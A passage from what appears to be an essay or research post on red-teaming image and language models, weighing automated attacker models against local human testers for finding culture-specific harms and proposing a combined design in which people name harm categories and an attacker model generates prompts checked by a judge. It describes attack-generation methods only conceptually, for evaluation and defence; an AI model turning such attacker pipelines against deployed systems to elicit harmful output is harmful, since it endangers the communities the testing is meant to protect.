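Cost limits how often anyone can repeat such work. The PLACES contracts allowed an average of $120 to $150 for each participant and supervisor. A university that recruited the maximum of 200 students and 15 lecturers to write 5,000 prompts would have paid them about $5 to $6.50 per prompt, excluding the researchers' time. IMDA found annotation the hardest part because it had to recruit people who knew each language and culture, train them and check their work.

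The work can also distress people. About 39% of the students in Punjab used a counsellor the project paid for. Automation spares people from writing the attacks, but someone may still have to read the results. Feffer and colleagues used only model-generated attacks, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

These objections are reasons to design human testing carefully, but they are not evidence that a machine would find the same harms. A student's inexperience with leases does not make an attacker model more likely to mention them.

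### The missing comparison

No study seems to have tested an automated attacker and local testers on the same target and counted the local harms each found. Gaikwad's first condition for refuting the argument about automated attackers requires such a test. Without one, it is unclear whether a machine would miss the harms found in these projects or find them quickly.

An automated attacker could probably find some of these examples. Many guidebooks mention the rule against shoes in Hindu temples, and a current model asked about religious taboos in India would very likely list it. Such examples give little support to the strong claim that an attacker cannot reach local harms. There may be much less text for a model to learn from about others, such as the current slang for a particular prejudice in Kano.

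PLACES offers an easy way to begin. Researchers could ask several models to list images that would offend people in Ghana, Karnataka and Punjab. People from those places could then check which of the harms the students reported appear on the lists. Repeating this without naming any place would test the weak claim that models rarely mention local harms unless directed to. The models would need to have been trained before the collection became public, since newer ones may have been trained on it.

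That would test knowledge but not the ability to attack. For a full comparison, an automated attacker could write prompts for the same image models. Four of the seven belong to the Stable Diffusion family, whose weights are public, so an outside team could run them again. Local reviewers would judge the images without knowing whether a student or a machine wrote each prompt. They should also look for harms that only the machine found, because the students may have missed some too.

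### People supply the categories and machines search them

A red team can use both local testers and an attacker model. Local people could name a harm and explain how to recognise it, and the model could then try hundreds of ways to produce it. In the earlier formula for the chance of a reward, naming the harm raises the chance that the attacker writes about it, and explaining how to recognise it raises the chance that the judge notices it.

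For jeonse, a housing adviser in Seoul could add "false reassurance to a tenant" to the list, with a rule that a sound answer must tell the tenant to check how much debt the property carries. A model would write 500 questions from tenants with different deposits, landlords and contracts, and a judge would apply the rule to each answer. The adviser would read a sample of the results, including some the judge had passed. An hour or two of the adviser's time might be enough to fill that gap in the list.

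Parts of this arrangement already exist. The African specialists who worked with Abdullahi and colleagues supplied questions that a model used to write rules for judges, and Quaye and colleagues used models to expand human-written prompts. IMDA plans to build benchmarks from the Singapore attacks and is looking for ways to automate more of the testing. None of these projects has yet shown that a complete system, from a new local category to a trained attacker and a local check, finds more than people or machines alone.

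A model can also miss harms that people have already found. In PLACES, Gemini 3 Pro sorted the students' comments into 60 groups for each region, with up to ten prompts in each group, before two researchers read them. The researchers then dropped any theme that appeared fewer than five times. They acknowledge that the model may have missed coherent non-Western themes entirely. If only one student in Mangalore had reported a serious local fraud, either step could have removed it. Having someone from the region read a random sample of the unsorted comments would help show how often this happens.

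Testers also have to be willing to use the tools. Of the 15 red-teamers whom Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available. A few used AI for specific parts of their attacks. That way of working would be better served by a tool that generates variations on a tester's category of harm for her to check than by one that also determines which harms to test.
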